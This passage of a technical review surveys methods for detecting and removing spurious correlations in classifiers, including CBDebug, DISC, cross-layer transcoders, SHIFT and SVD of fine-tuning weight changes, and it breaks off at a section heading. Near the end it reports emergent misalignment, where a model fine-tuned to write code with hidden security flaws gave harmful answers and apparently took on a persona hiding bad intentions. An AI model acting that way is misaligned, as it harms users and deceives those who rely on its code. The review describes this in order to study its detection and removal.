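The two models in the test get their concepts in different ways. PIP-Net learns its own from the training images, and each one is a type of image patch, such as a clump of bamboo. The other model, a post-hoc concept bottleneck, starts from a list of words. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, designed it to turn a finished network into a bottleneck model without concept labels. Enouen and Galhotra built theirs on CLIP, a network that represents images and text as vectors in the same space, so that a picture of a lake lies close to the word "lake". If z is the vector for an image and c the vector for a concept, then

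concept activation = (z · c) / (c · c)

A linear layer computes the answer from these activations. Its training penalises large weights, so most weights end up at zero. The word list for Waterbirds had more than 500 entries, including bird attributes, scenery and household objects. The trained post-hoc models used about 10 to 30 concepts, while PIP-Net used 100 to 200.

Six computer science students inspected both models on two datasets, Waterbirds and a version of MetaShift. The MetaShift version contains photographs of cats and dogs, and the cue is whether the picture was taken indoors or outdoors. The students saw the ten patches that most strongly activated each PIP-Net concept, but only the words for the post-hoc model's concepts. They marked concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task, such as "beach" or "forest".

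The students' instructions made this fairly easy because they included an example of a wolf classifier that relies on snow and a note that some entries in the word list were potentially spurious. An engineer who receives an unfamiliar model doesn't get these hints.

### Why deletion can make a model worse

Deleting the marked concepts raised PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 71.9% to 74.4%. It lowered the post-hoc model's accuracy from 25.8% to 13.9%, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. The post-hoc model's results also varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points. Because accuracy cannot be negative, a spread that wide around 13.9% means that at least one session ended above the original 25.8%.

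Simple arithmetic can cause such a collapse. Without its water weight, the invented waterbird classifier gives a duck on a lake a score of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and it classifies every bird as a landbird. The constant of −2 was right only for scores that included water. Changing it to −0.5 gives both ducks a score of 0.4 and the sparrow −0.4, which classifies all three correctly.

Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, saw this happen in a model that replaces each weight with a learned curve. After they deleted background concepts such as "harbor" and "lake", accuracy on landbirds photographed on water rose from 58.0% to 97.7%, but accuracy on waterbirds fell from 89.3% to 36.1% on water and from 34.9% to 11.7% on land. The edited model classified most birds as landbirds.

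Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that rescaling a class's remaining weights after deleting a concept can help. They trained models on pictures in which one class always appeared with a particular companion, such as tables with dogs, and tested them on pictures without it. Deleting the companion concept raised accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%. Also enlarging the class's remaining weights to restore their original total raised it to 75.0%.

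Enouen and Galhotra give two more reasons why deleting concepts can fail. The remaining concepts may carry the same signal through concept leakage, and the model may never have learned to use better concepts.

The experiments by Bénard and colleagues provide good evidence of leakage. They retrained their model using only four concepts, all describing birds: "hooked seabird beak", "duck-like body", "gull-like body" and "tree-clinging-like body". The model recognised 82.7% of waterbirds on water but only 41.3% on land. If the concepts responded only to the bird, the background would make no difference. CLIP may well score "seabird" higher when the picture contains sea, and "tree-clinging" higher when it contains trees.

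A model that uses few concepts also has few others to rely on when one fails. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that this is why the post-hoc model suffered more than PIP-Net. In an extreme case from Bénard and colleagues, a linear bottleneck with about ten concepts per class learned to recognise beds from photographs that mostly included cats. It identified 78% of beds in pictures with dogs, but none after the researchers deleted the concept "cat".

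Deletion did work in an earlier study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues. They showed 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers the ten strongest concepts for one class in each of nine models. On average, participants deleted between three and four concepts per model and took 34 seconds. Accuracy on the class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, whereas deleting the same number at random lowered it to 60.4%. Retraining on images from the new setting gave 82.4%, so the participants achieved about half of that gain without new data. Post-hoc models can use many more concepts than the models Enouen and Galhotra tested. Bénard and colleagues cite about 50 per class on another dataset, which would leave many after a few deletions.

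### Ordinary retraining finds another background

Because retraining the last layer can correct a badly chosen constant, Enouen and Galhotra also retrained the models on the original images after deleting the marked concepts. The post-hoc model's worst-group accuracy rose to 33.2% on Waterbirds but ended at its starting value of 84.4% on MetaShift. PIP-Net, which they retrained in full, reached 72.5% on Waterbirds, lower than with deletion alone.

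Concepts that tracked the background still helped the model classify the training images. The students could reject only concepts that the model was already using, and the word list contained other names for the same scenery. After ordinary retraining, "water" was among the top concepts for waterbirds. The five strongest concepts for landbirds changed as follows.

| Original model | Ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
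|---|---|---|
| Olive crown | Olive upper tail | Olive upper tail |
| Tree-clinging-like body | **Bamboo** | Iridescent bill |
| **Forest** | Green primary color | Blue upper tail |
| Olive upper tail | Tree-clinging-like body | Olive crown |
| **Tree** | Olive breast | Hawk-like body |

All five CBDebug concepts are names of bird features, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable for fine-grained concepts. For waterbirds, CBDebug's top five included "orange wings", "orange eyes" and "orange nape", which do not describe gulls or albatrosses.

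### Weighting images by how unusual they are

CBDebug tries to make the background useless for predicting the bird. It first runs every training image through the model and records the activations of the rejected concepts. It uses these activations in place of manual background labels.

The next step is permutation weighting, which Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi (2019), in *Permutation Weighting*, developed for estimating the effects of treatments that people did not receive at random, such as intensive care in the pneumonia records. The method gives each case a weight that makes treatment and patient characteristics unrelated. CBDebug does the same for bird and background:

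1. Make a table with one row per image, containing its label and its activations for the rejected concepts.
2. Copy the table and shuffle the labels in the copy, which breaks any link between label and background.
3. Train a classifier to tell the real rows from the shuffled ones. Let η be its estimated probability that a row is shuffled.
4. Give each image the weight u = η / (1 − η).

A waterbird image with a high activation for "forest" is rare in the real table but more common in the shuffled one. If its η is 0.8, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A waterbird image with a high activation for "lake" might have an η of 0.2 and a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The forest image then counts 16 times as much in training as the lake image.

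The formula works because the two tables are the same size. If a combination of label and background makes up a share P of the real rows and Q of the shuffled rows, then η = Q / (P + Q), so the weight η / (1 − η) equals Q / P. Multiplying P by this weight gives Q, the share the combination would have if label and background were unrelated.

For Waterbirds, the ideal weights can be calculated from the known group sizes. Waterbirds make up 23.2% of the training images, and 74.1% of the images have land backgrounds. If bird type and background were unrelated, waterbirds on land would make up 0.232 × 0.741 = 17.2% of the images. They make up 1.17%, so their ideal weight is 17.2 / 1.17, or about 14.7. Enouen and Galhotra report the average weights that CBDebug estimated from one student's feedback.

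| Group | Ideal weight | CBDebug's average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.27 | 0.6 |

CBDebug's weights favoured the right groups, but only about half as strongly as they should have. Before weighting, 5% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds were on land. The weights raised the waterbird share to about 39% and lowered the landbird share to about 88%, whereas ideal weights would make both 74%. Much of the correlation between bird type and background therefore remains, perhaps because the concept activations measure the background imperfectly.

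Weighting also needs at least a few counterexamples. Arbour and colleagues assume that every combination can occur. The training set that Bénard and colleagues used had no waterbirds on land, so there would have been no such images to weight more heavily.

### Blending in a different background

If a few images have very large weights, training can become unstable. CBDebug therefore also alters some of the common images, with a probability that depends on their weight:

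probability = ((largest weight − u) / (largest weight − smallest weight))²

If the weights range from 0.25 to 4, CBDebug always alters an image with a weight of 0.25, has a 64% chance of altering one with a weight of 1, and never alters one with a weight of 4. For the post-hoc model, it blends 75% of the original image with 25% of a generated picture of a rejected concept, such as bamboo. For PIP-Net, it pastes in patches that strongly activated rejected concepts. The label stays the same, so an image of a waterbird with bamboo added is still labeled as a waterbird.

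The blending comes from DISC, a method that *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) introduced to find spurious concepts without human feedback. DISC sorts training images into clusters and measures how strongly each cluster would push the model to associate a concept with a class. If the push varies widely between clusters, DISC treats the concept as spurious. For instance, beds appear with some cats and not others, while the shape of a cat is much the same in every cluster. DISC then blends pictures of beds into images of dogs, and repeats the process throughout training.

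On Waterbirds, DISC most strongly identified "bamboo", "forest" and "flowerpot" as spurious for landbirds. When the researchers removed "bamboo" and "forest" from its list of concepts, it selected "canopy", "ground" and "plant" instead, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. In ordinary retraining, such substitutes lead the model to rely on the background again, but they help DISC because a picture of a canopy can balance the training images almost as well as a picture of a forest.

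DISC reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. But on this dataset, Wu and colleagues also gave extra weight to the rare groups, which requires knowing the background of each training image.

DISC blends a concept only into classes that do not normally go with it, whereas CBDebug picks a rejected concept at random and may add a lake to a picture of a duck already on a lake. This may be why blending alone did not improve the post-hoc model on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy was 25.9%. DISC also did worse when Wu and colleagues made it choose concepts at random.

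### How well the repair worked

In the last step, CBDebug retrains the model on the weighted and altered images. Enouen and Galhotra retrained all of PIP-Net but only the last layer of the post-hoc model. The table shows worst-group accuracy with the students' feedback.

| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
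| Deletion | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Reweighting alone | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| Blending or pasting alone | 75.5% | 55.6% | 25.9% | 86.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

CBDebug had the best result in three of the four columns. Its largest gain was in the post-hoc model on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy rose from 25.8% to 51.9%, which is still only about as good as guessing. Reweighting alone had higher worst-group accuracy there, though the difference is small compared with CBDebug's standard deviation of 16.2 points. Reweighting also had higher average accuracy, at 80.0% compared with 73.6%. CBDebug's gain is probably not due to chance, but a single session could end far above or below the 51.9% mean.

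Methods that use the true background labels do much better. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports 92.9% for Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining and 86.0% for Sagawa and colleagues' method, which concentrates training on the worst group. The best concept-based model in that comparison reached 72.0%. PIP-Net's 79.4% compares well with that, although the underlying networks differ.

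Some other methods need neither background labels nor human feedback. They give extra weight to images that a model classifies wrongly or with difficulty, on the assumption that these images lack the cue. Enouen and Galhotra tried two of these methods on PIP-Net, which reached 71.7% on Waterbirds with Just Train Twice and 75.4% with Learning from Failure. But Wu and colleagues report 86.7% for Just Train Twice with a different network, so its weak result on PIP-Net may be due to the network or to how Enouen and Galhotra tuned the method.

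### Feedback from people and from a language model

Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the students with GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model. Their prompt defined a concept as spurious if it was not a physical attribute of the object or merely tended to accompany the label. This let them test the post-hoc model on two more datasets. In CelebA, the task is to distinguish blonde from dark hair, and the spurious cue is gender. In ISIC, the task is to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions, and the spurious cues include rulers and ink marks in the photographs.

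| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, worst group | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | ISIC, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 84.5% | 8.7% | 76.2% | 0.393 |
| Deletion | 2.5% | 79.6% | 6.5% | 19.9% | 0.417 |
| Ordinary retraining | 38.0% | 83.0% | 22.2% | 79.9% | 0.377 |
| Reweighting alone | 61.9% | 84.1% | 53.3% | 73.9% | 0.526 |
| CBDebug | 58.3% | 87.5% | 51.3% | 68.7% | 0.580 |

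On CelebA, CBDebug greatly improved accuracy on the worst group but lowered average accuracy by 7.5 points. Reweighting alone did better on both measures. After retraining with CBDebug, the model's top concepts for dark hair included "dark color", but also "granite", "mirror" and "house", which make little sense for classifying hair.

The original ISIC model's AUC was below 0.5, which is worse than chance. CBDebug raised it to 0.580 (standard deviation 0.116), which is still too low for diagnosing skin cancer. Blending alone lowered the AUC to 0.186. When Enouen and Galhotra combined blending with reweighting, they used less blending on ISIC than on the other datasets because generated pictures can make medical images unrealistic.

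With CBDebug, GPT-3.5-turbo's feedback gave a better result than the students' on Waterbirds (58.3% compared with 51.9%) and a slightly worse one on MetaShift (87.5% compared with 89.3%). Given the variation between runs, neither source was clearly better. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected more concepts on average, which may explain why deletion alone did even more damage with its feedback on Waterbirds, reducing worst-group accuracy to 2.5%.

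The students often disagreed about the words that serve as the post-hoc model's concepts. Two students judged each trained model, and on Waterbirds their average agreement was 51.4% for these words, compared with 97.9% for PIP-Net's patches. On MetaShift, the figures were 44.8% and 82.4%. If agreement means the share of concepts that both students judged alike, two people answering at random would agree about as often on the words. Patches show what a concept responds to, but it is hard to tell what a word such as "porous" or "lacelike" has to do with birds.

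CBDebug still improved the post-hoc model on average, probably because rejecting different concepts can lead to similar weights. One student may reject "lake" and another "harbor", but both concepts have high activations for pictures with water. Enouen and Galhotra caution that inaccurate or malicious feedback could undo the gains.

Even careful judges can miss leakage if they see only the concepts' names. "Tree-clinging-like body" describes a physical attribute, so it passes the language model's test even if its activation partly measures trees. One way to check would be to paste the same bird onto several backgrounds and see whether the activation changes.

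CBDebug also treats a rejected concept as spurious for every class. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) point out in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* that snow may be good evidence for "winter" but irrelevant to "wolf". Their method, ProtoPDebug, lets a user forbid a patch for one class or for all of them, then penalises the model during retraining if its concepts for those classes still respond to the patch. In the comparison by Enouen and Galhotra, ProtoPDebug left PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds practically unchanged, at 71.6%. That test had only two classes and the cue was spurious for both, so ProtoPDebug could not benefit from feedback about a single class.

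## Spurious correlations read from a vision transformer's weights

Enouen and Galhotra needed people or a language model to pick out the unwanted concepts before they could repair a classifier. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, propose a rule for finding such concepts in a vision transformer without human labels. The rule compares the weights between concepts with how often the concepts occur together, and flags a concept that has a strong weight to the answer but rarely occurs with it. In the protein model, by contrast, a near-zero weight revealed a concept that the model did not use for its output.

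### The cross-layer transcoder

Each layer of a vision transformer has two parts. The attention part moves information between image patches, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each patch separately. Both parts add their results to a running total for each patch, a list of numbers that later layers take as input.

A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that imitates the MLPs using a large dictionary of features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used one in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to study how language models reach their answers. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its weights describe how one set of features produces the next.

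Every feature has one encoder vector and several decoder vectors. The transcoder takes the dot product of the encoder vector and the patch's current activations, and the feature becomes active if the result exceeds a learned threshold. An active feature adds its decoder vectors to the transcoder's imitation of the MLP outputs in its own layer and all later ones. Training reduces the difference between the imitated and real outputs and penalizes active features. Chen and colleagues used 6,144 features per layer and a sparsity setting of 35, which is roughly the number active at once.

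The weight from a source feature s to a later target feature t is

weight = (sum of s's decoder vectors for the layers before t) · (encoder vector of t)

Suppose a "graffiti" feature in layer 3 adds (0.2, 0.1) there and (0.3, −0.1) in layer 4, for a sum of (0.5, 0). If a "freight car" feature in layer 5 has the encoder vector (2, 4), the weight between the two features is 0.5 × 2 + 0 × 4 = 1.0. Each extra unit of graffiti activation adds one unit to the number that is checked against the "freight car" feature's threshold. This weight is the same for every input, like the outgoing weights in the protein model.

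### Strong weights that do nothing

The transformer represents each patch with 768 numbers, but the transcoder has 73,728 features across its 12 layers. The features' vectors cannot all be at right angles, so unrelated features often have sizeable weights between them by accident. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference and warn that two features can have a large weight between them even if they never activate together, in which case the weight has no effect on the model's behaviour.

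Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by how often both features are active:

adjusted weight = share of cases in which s and t are both active × weight

A weight of 2 between features active together 1% of the time becomes 0.02. A weight of 0.5 between features active together 20% of the time becomes 0.1, so the connection with the smaller original weight now ranks higher.

Ameisen and colleagues had made a similar correction that also accounts for how strongly the features activate. With it, more of the top connections made sense, but some pairs with tiny original weights also rose to the top. The correction therefore removes interference but also favours features that are active often.

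### Ablating the ten strongest concepts

To test the adjusted weights, Chen and colleagues found the ten concepts with the highest adjusted weights for each of 50 random ImageNet classes. They ablated each class's ten concepts by setting them to their average values, then measured accuracy on that class. They repeated the test with concepts chosen at random, by the original weights alone, and by joint activation alone.

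| Model | No ablation | Random concepts | Original weights | Joint activation | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Supervised transformer | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The adjusted weights found the most important concepts in all three models. Ablating random concepts raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.06 (see the random column), which gives a sense of how much accuracy can change by chance. The result for CLIP is clear compared with that change, but the adjusted weights' 0.05 advantage over the original weights in DINO could be noise.

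Random concepts are also a weak baseline, because most features are inactive in most images and replacing one with its average usually changes little. The joint-activation column is a fairer test because it contains concepts that are active alongside the class.

### Graffiti and bird feeders

The detection rule starts from the feature that most influences the score for a class. It then considers every earlier feature that feeds into it, and counts how often the two are active in the same image. For this count, Chen and colleagues used pictures of the class from ImageNet and two other photograph collections, to avoid relying on the habits of a single dataset. They sort the features into three types:

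| Weight to the class feature | Active together in pictures of the class | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Often | Causal |
| Weak | Often | Shared by many classes |
| Strong | Rarely | Spurious |

In a transformer trained on ImageNet, the rule marked "graffiti" as spurious for freight cars and "bird feeder" as spurious for hummingbirds.

Both findings agree with earlier work in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022). The researchers split each class's score into components, and a person looked through the top ten for each class. They then searched nine million photographs for ones that showed a spurious cue but not the object. Four networks all labelled 179 pictures without a freight car as "freight car". The same search gave 77 pictures for hummingbirds, but many showed red flowers, so the researchers added photographs of feeders from Flickr. The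 networks also labelled pictures of bees on a feeder as hummingbirds.

These networks were different from the one Chen and colleagues examined. But Neuhaus and colleagues found that such cues carry over between networks trained on ImageNet, including vision transformers, so both examples are probably real.

Two correct examples are weak evidence of how often the rule is right. Chen and colleagues give no cut-offs for "strong" and "rarely" and do not report how many other concepts the rule flagged. Neuhaus and colleagues had already listed 322 spurious features in 233 ImageNet classes, and that list could be used to check the rule. Finding those features took about 13 hours of one person's time, plus a check by a second person, so an automatic rule saves less work than it might seem. Someone still has to look at the images to learn that a flagged feature represents graffiti.

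### Which weight the rule uses

Interference also produces strong weights between features that are rarely active together. Whether the rule can separate spurious correlations from interference depends on which weight it uses.

Chen and colleagues measure reliance by "the edge weights in the global concept circuit", which they define as the adjusted weights. But their rule requires "high global weights", and they use "global weight" for both the original and the adjusted weights. If the rule used the original weights, it would select exactly the pairs they warn against trusting.

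The adjusted weights are a better choice because two features that are never active together get a weight of zero. If they are sometimes active together, the source feature influences the target, even if the connection arose by accident. However, the adjustment makes rare cues harder to find. A cue active with the target 1% of the time needs an original weight 20 times as large as a cue active with it 20% of the time to get the same adjusted weight.

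The two counts of joint activation may also come from different images. The adjusted weight uses the data in general, whereas the rule uses only pictures of the class. A cue could therefore be common in the first count and rare in the second. For example, graffiti on walls and buses might often activate the "freight car" feature, which would be good evidence of a spurious link. The ablation test did not cover this situation, because it removed the concepts with the highest adjusted weights rather than the ones the rule flags.

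Even with the right weight, the rule can miss the most common kind of spurious correlation. If the pictures used for counting had the same bias as the Waterbirds training set, water would have a strong weight and frequent joint activation, so the rule would classify it as causal. Adding other photograph collections helps only if they have different biases, and most photographs of ducks include water. The bird feeder correlation was easier to catch because a feeder was clearly visible in only 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%.

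The rule can also flag good evidence that is rare. For example, a freight car's coupling identifies it well but may be out of view in most pictures.

### Where the transcoder differs from the network

All these weights belong to the transcoder, which only approximates the transformer. To test how good the approximation is, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained several kinds of transcoder for CLIP and ran the model with their outputs in place of the MLPs. On 100 ImageNet classes, replacing every MLP with the kind of transcoder that Chen and colleagues use lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 71.6% in a version of CLIP with large patches, and from 84.3% to 83.1% in one with smaller patches. Errors build up from layer to layer, and replacing the MLPs in only the last few layers did almost no harm.

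A transcoder can also reproduce a network's outputs without reproducing the steps that led to them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a tiny hand-built network that computes a logical formula in two steps. The transcoder matched the network's outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had learned to compute the final answer directly from the inputs, because training penalizes giving an early feature more decoder vectors less than activating a later feature. In the same way, a direct weight from "graffiti" to "freight car" might hide an intermediate concept such as "painted metal panel".

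The weight formula also leaves out attention. A feeder and the bird beside it usually occupy different patches, so attention has to carry the feeder's influence to the bird's patches. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their transcoders reflect attention only indirectly.

### Removing backgrounds from Waterbirds

Chen and colleagues also tried to remove a spurious correlation from a linear classifier on top of CLIP. They traced which features influenced the classifier's answers on particular images, rather than using the detection rule. To do this, they multiplied each feature's activation by the gradient of the features that it feeds into. They traced features separately for training images with water backgrounds and those with land backgrounds. They assumed that features found for both groups described birds and that features found for only one group described the background, then ablated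 the background features.

The method therefore requires someone to know the background of each training image. It may also remove useful features such as "webbed feet", which might appear only in the water set because nearly all the waterbirds in the training data are on water.

| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Random active features removed | 1.00 | 0.22 |
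| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK sparse autoencoder | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The strongest baseline, SpLiCE, describes a CLIP image as a sum of a few words. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) removes hand-picked words, such as "bamboo" and "rainforest", and reports the same accuracies as the table's rows for SpLiCE and the original classifier. Chen and colleagues probably copied these figures, in which case their own method may have started from a slightly different classifier.

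A larger problem is that both groups in the table are on land. An edit that only made the classifier answer "waterbird" more often would also raise the second column and slightly lower the first. It would reduce accuracy on landbirds on water, which the table omits. Edits can cause such shifts. Removing random features, for example, pushed the answers toward "landbird". Without results for the two groups on water, the gain from 0.48 to 0.71 does not show that the classifier relies less on the background.

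The table also omits a method from the same laboratory. In *Inside the Visual Mind*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) edit concepts found by a sparse autoencoder. CLIP classified one picture of a waterbird on land as "landbird" with 54% confidence. When they set the concepts "tree" and "rock" to zero, CLIP classified it as "waterbird" with 89% confidence. The abstract reports a 48.2% improvement in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. If that is a relative gain from the same starting accuracy of 0.48, the result is 0.71, which matches the transcoder's.

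### Learning from the model's mistakes

In May 2026, a few months before the transcoder study, *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) described another way to find spurious concepts in a model without changing its weights. The method needs new images with class labels, but no labels for backgrounds or other cues.

For each class, the researchers cut patches from the images the model assigned to that class. They approximate the patches' activations near the end of the network as sums of about ten directions. Neither the directions nor their strengths can be negative, so each concept is either absent or present to some degree.

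The search for spurious concepts uses two kinds of mistake. For the class "waterbird", a false negative is a waterbird that the model calls a landbird, and a false positive is a landbird that it calls a waterbird. For each mistake, the researchers calculate how the activations would have to change to correct the answer:

new activations = old activations − step size × gradient of the error

They then check which concepts have switched on or off. In the invented classifier, an image of a duck on grass already has a high value for webbed feet but a value near zero for water. Correcting the answer raises both values, but only water goes from nearly absent to present. For a sparrow by a lake, the correction switches the water concept off.

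The score for a concept averages the two effects:

score = ½ × (net share of false negatives in which it switches on + net share of false positives in which it switches off)

Suppose a "sea" concept is active in 10% of false negatives before the correction and 80% afterwards. Among false positives, it is active in 80% before and 20% afterwards. Its score is ½ × (0.7 + 0.6) = 0.65. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts that score above 0.55, a threshold they chose by checking scores against the known cues in Waterbirds and in a set of coloured digits.

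The reasoning assumes that a misclassified waterbird still shows its waterbird features. If grass hides a duck's feet, the correction may add "webbed feet", and the method would count the addition as evidence against a valid concept.

On Waterbirds, the method flagged about four concepts per model, including dense vegetation for landbirds and open water for waterbirds. The results were less clear for the gender cue in CelebA. Some flagged concepts covered make-up or hair length, which are plausible stand-ins for gender. Another covered only dark hair, which a model should use to decide that someone is not blond.

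The researchers then subtracted the flagged concepts from each new image's activations, rescaled the activations to their original overall size, and ran the rest of the model to get a prediction. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over ten training runs.

| Dataset | Original model | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
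| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

On Waterbirds, average accuracy also rose, from 82.1% to 86.4%. A shift toward one answer cannot explain the gain, because the worst-group figure covers all four combinations of bird and background. The gain is therefore better evidence than the transcoder result, although the final accuracy is lower and the two studies used different networks. Retraining with background labels still works much better. The CelebA result is less certain because removing random concepts gave scores with a spread of 17.9 points.

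The method failed on the coloured digits, where colour was the spurious cue. Removing the flagged concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the images used to find them. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the concepts mixed colour with the shape of the digit.

The method also flagged one or two concepts per model on average in models trained without any link between colour and digit. Removing these concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%. None of these false positives scored above 0.7, so a stricter threshold would have excluded them, but it might also have missed real cues.

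This method can find a cue only if the model makes mistakes that involve it. In ImageNet's training images, hummingbird feeders appear only with hummingbirds, and Neuhaus and colleagues point out that ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the model's reliance on them. If feeders appear only with hummingbirds in the new images too, they cannot cause false positives. Chen and colleagues' rule does not require mistakes, so it can still flag the feeder.

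## Text models that rely on the wrong cue

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built a text version of the hummingbird feeder problem. Their training set contained only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

A linear classifier trained on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, gave answers on the test set that matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that it identified the profession correctly about 99% of the time for male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the time for female professors and male nurses.

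### Sorting features by hand

Marks and colleagues repaired the classifier with a method they call SHIFT:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to rewrite Pythia's activations as features, and estimate how much removing each feature would change the classifier's error on the training biographies. This left 67 important features.
2. Read the texts that activate each feature most, and judge whether it is relevant to the profession. The researchers rejected 55 features, including some that promote words associated with women.
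3. Ablate the rejected features.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies with those features still removed.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablation | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

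The classifier in the last row is the upper bound because it was trained on balanced data, where gender did not help predict profession. SHIFT with retraining matched its average accuracy and came within three points on the worst group, without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors. Human judgement also worked well for choosing which features to remove. When the researchers used the balanced data to choose 55 features instead, average accuracy was again 88.5%, but accuracy on the worst group was only 62.9%.

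But the task may have been too easy. An Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, describes a much simpler repair, which is to delete pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and train on what remains. A classifier reading an early layer of Pythia then reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% on the worst group. Within SHIFT itself, ablating only the ten rejected features at the model's input, where features mostly stand for individual words, gave 85.6%. A few words carry most of the information about gender, which may also explain why retraining worked here. Retraining led the bird classifiers back to the background, perhaps because scenery has many substitutes.

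A commenter on the post accepts the criticism but points out that SHIFT can reveal a correlation nobody had noticed, while deleting words requires knowing the cue beforehand. The biography experiment could not test this advantage because the researchers had created the correlation themselves.

Later studies automated the human's job of choosing features. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), a language model or a probe for gender chooses them, though the probe needs the gender labels that SHIFT was designed not to need. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) extends the test to Gemma-2-9B, a much larger model, and reports that a different way of selecting features works about as well as SHIFT.

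### What fine-tuning adds to the weights

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, May 2026) proposed looking for unwanted cues in the changes fine-tuning makes to the model's weights.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues take their main example from Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 fine-tuned a model to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the training data presented the same flawed code as teaching material. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues conclude that the original examples taught the model both to write flawed code and to adopt the persona of someone hiding bad intentions.

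To separate the two, they take the change in each weight matrix, ΔW, and split it into simple pieces with a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁ × u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂ × u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction v in the layer's input and produces output along one direction u. The number σ is the piece's strength. The strongest piece comes first, and its directions, u₁ and v₁, are the top singular vectors.

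A persona that runs through the whole dataset should dominate the first piece, because every example pushes the weights the same way. If the persona contributes a push of size 4 in each of 10,000 examples, the pushes add up to 40,000. Suppose the task's average push has size 1 and is spread evenly over 25 directions, because code can be insecure in many ways. Each direction then gets 1/√25 = 0.2 per example, or 2,000 in total. Random differences between examples mostly cancel out, leaving about √10,000 = 100.

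The theorem turns this into a guarantee. Let a be the size of the persona's average push, m the size of the task's average push, and r the number of directions over which the task spreads. Then

overlap ≥ 1 − 2m / (a√r) − a term that shrinks as the dataset grows

The overlap is 1 if the top singular vectors match the persona's directions exactly and 0 if either is at right angles to its counterpart. In the example, the guarantee is 1 − 2 / (4 × 5) = 0.9, minus the small last term. It depends on three assumptions:

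- The persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, and only the strength varies.
- The task is varied enough to spread over many directions about equally.
- The persona's push is much larger than the task's, because the original model did not expect the two to go together.

The theorem also treats ΔW as a simple sum of pushes. In real training, each push depends on the earlier ones, so the guarantee is only approximate even if all three assumptions hold.

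### Three tests of the top singular vectors

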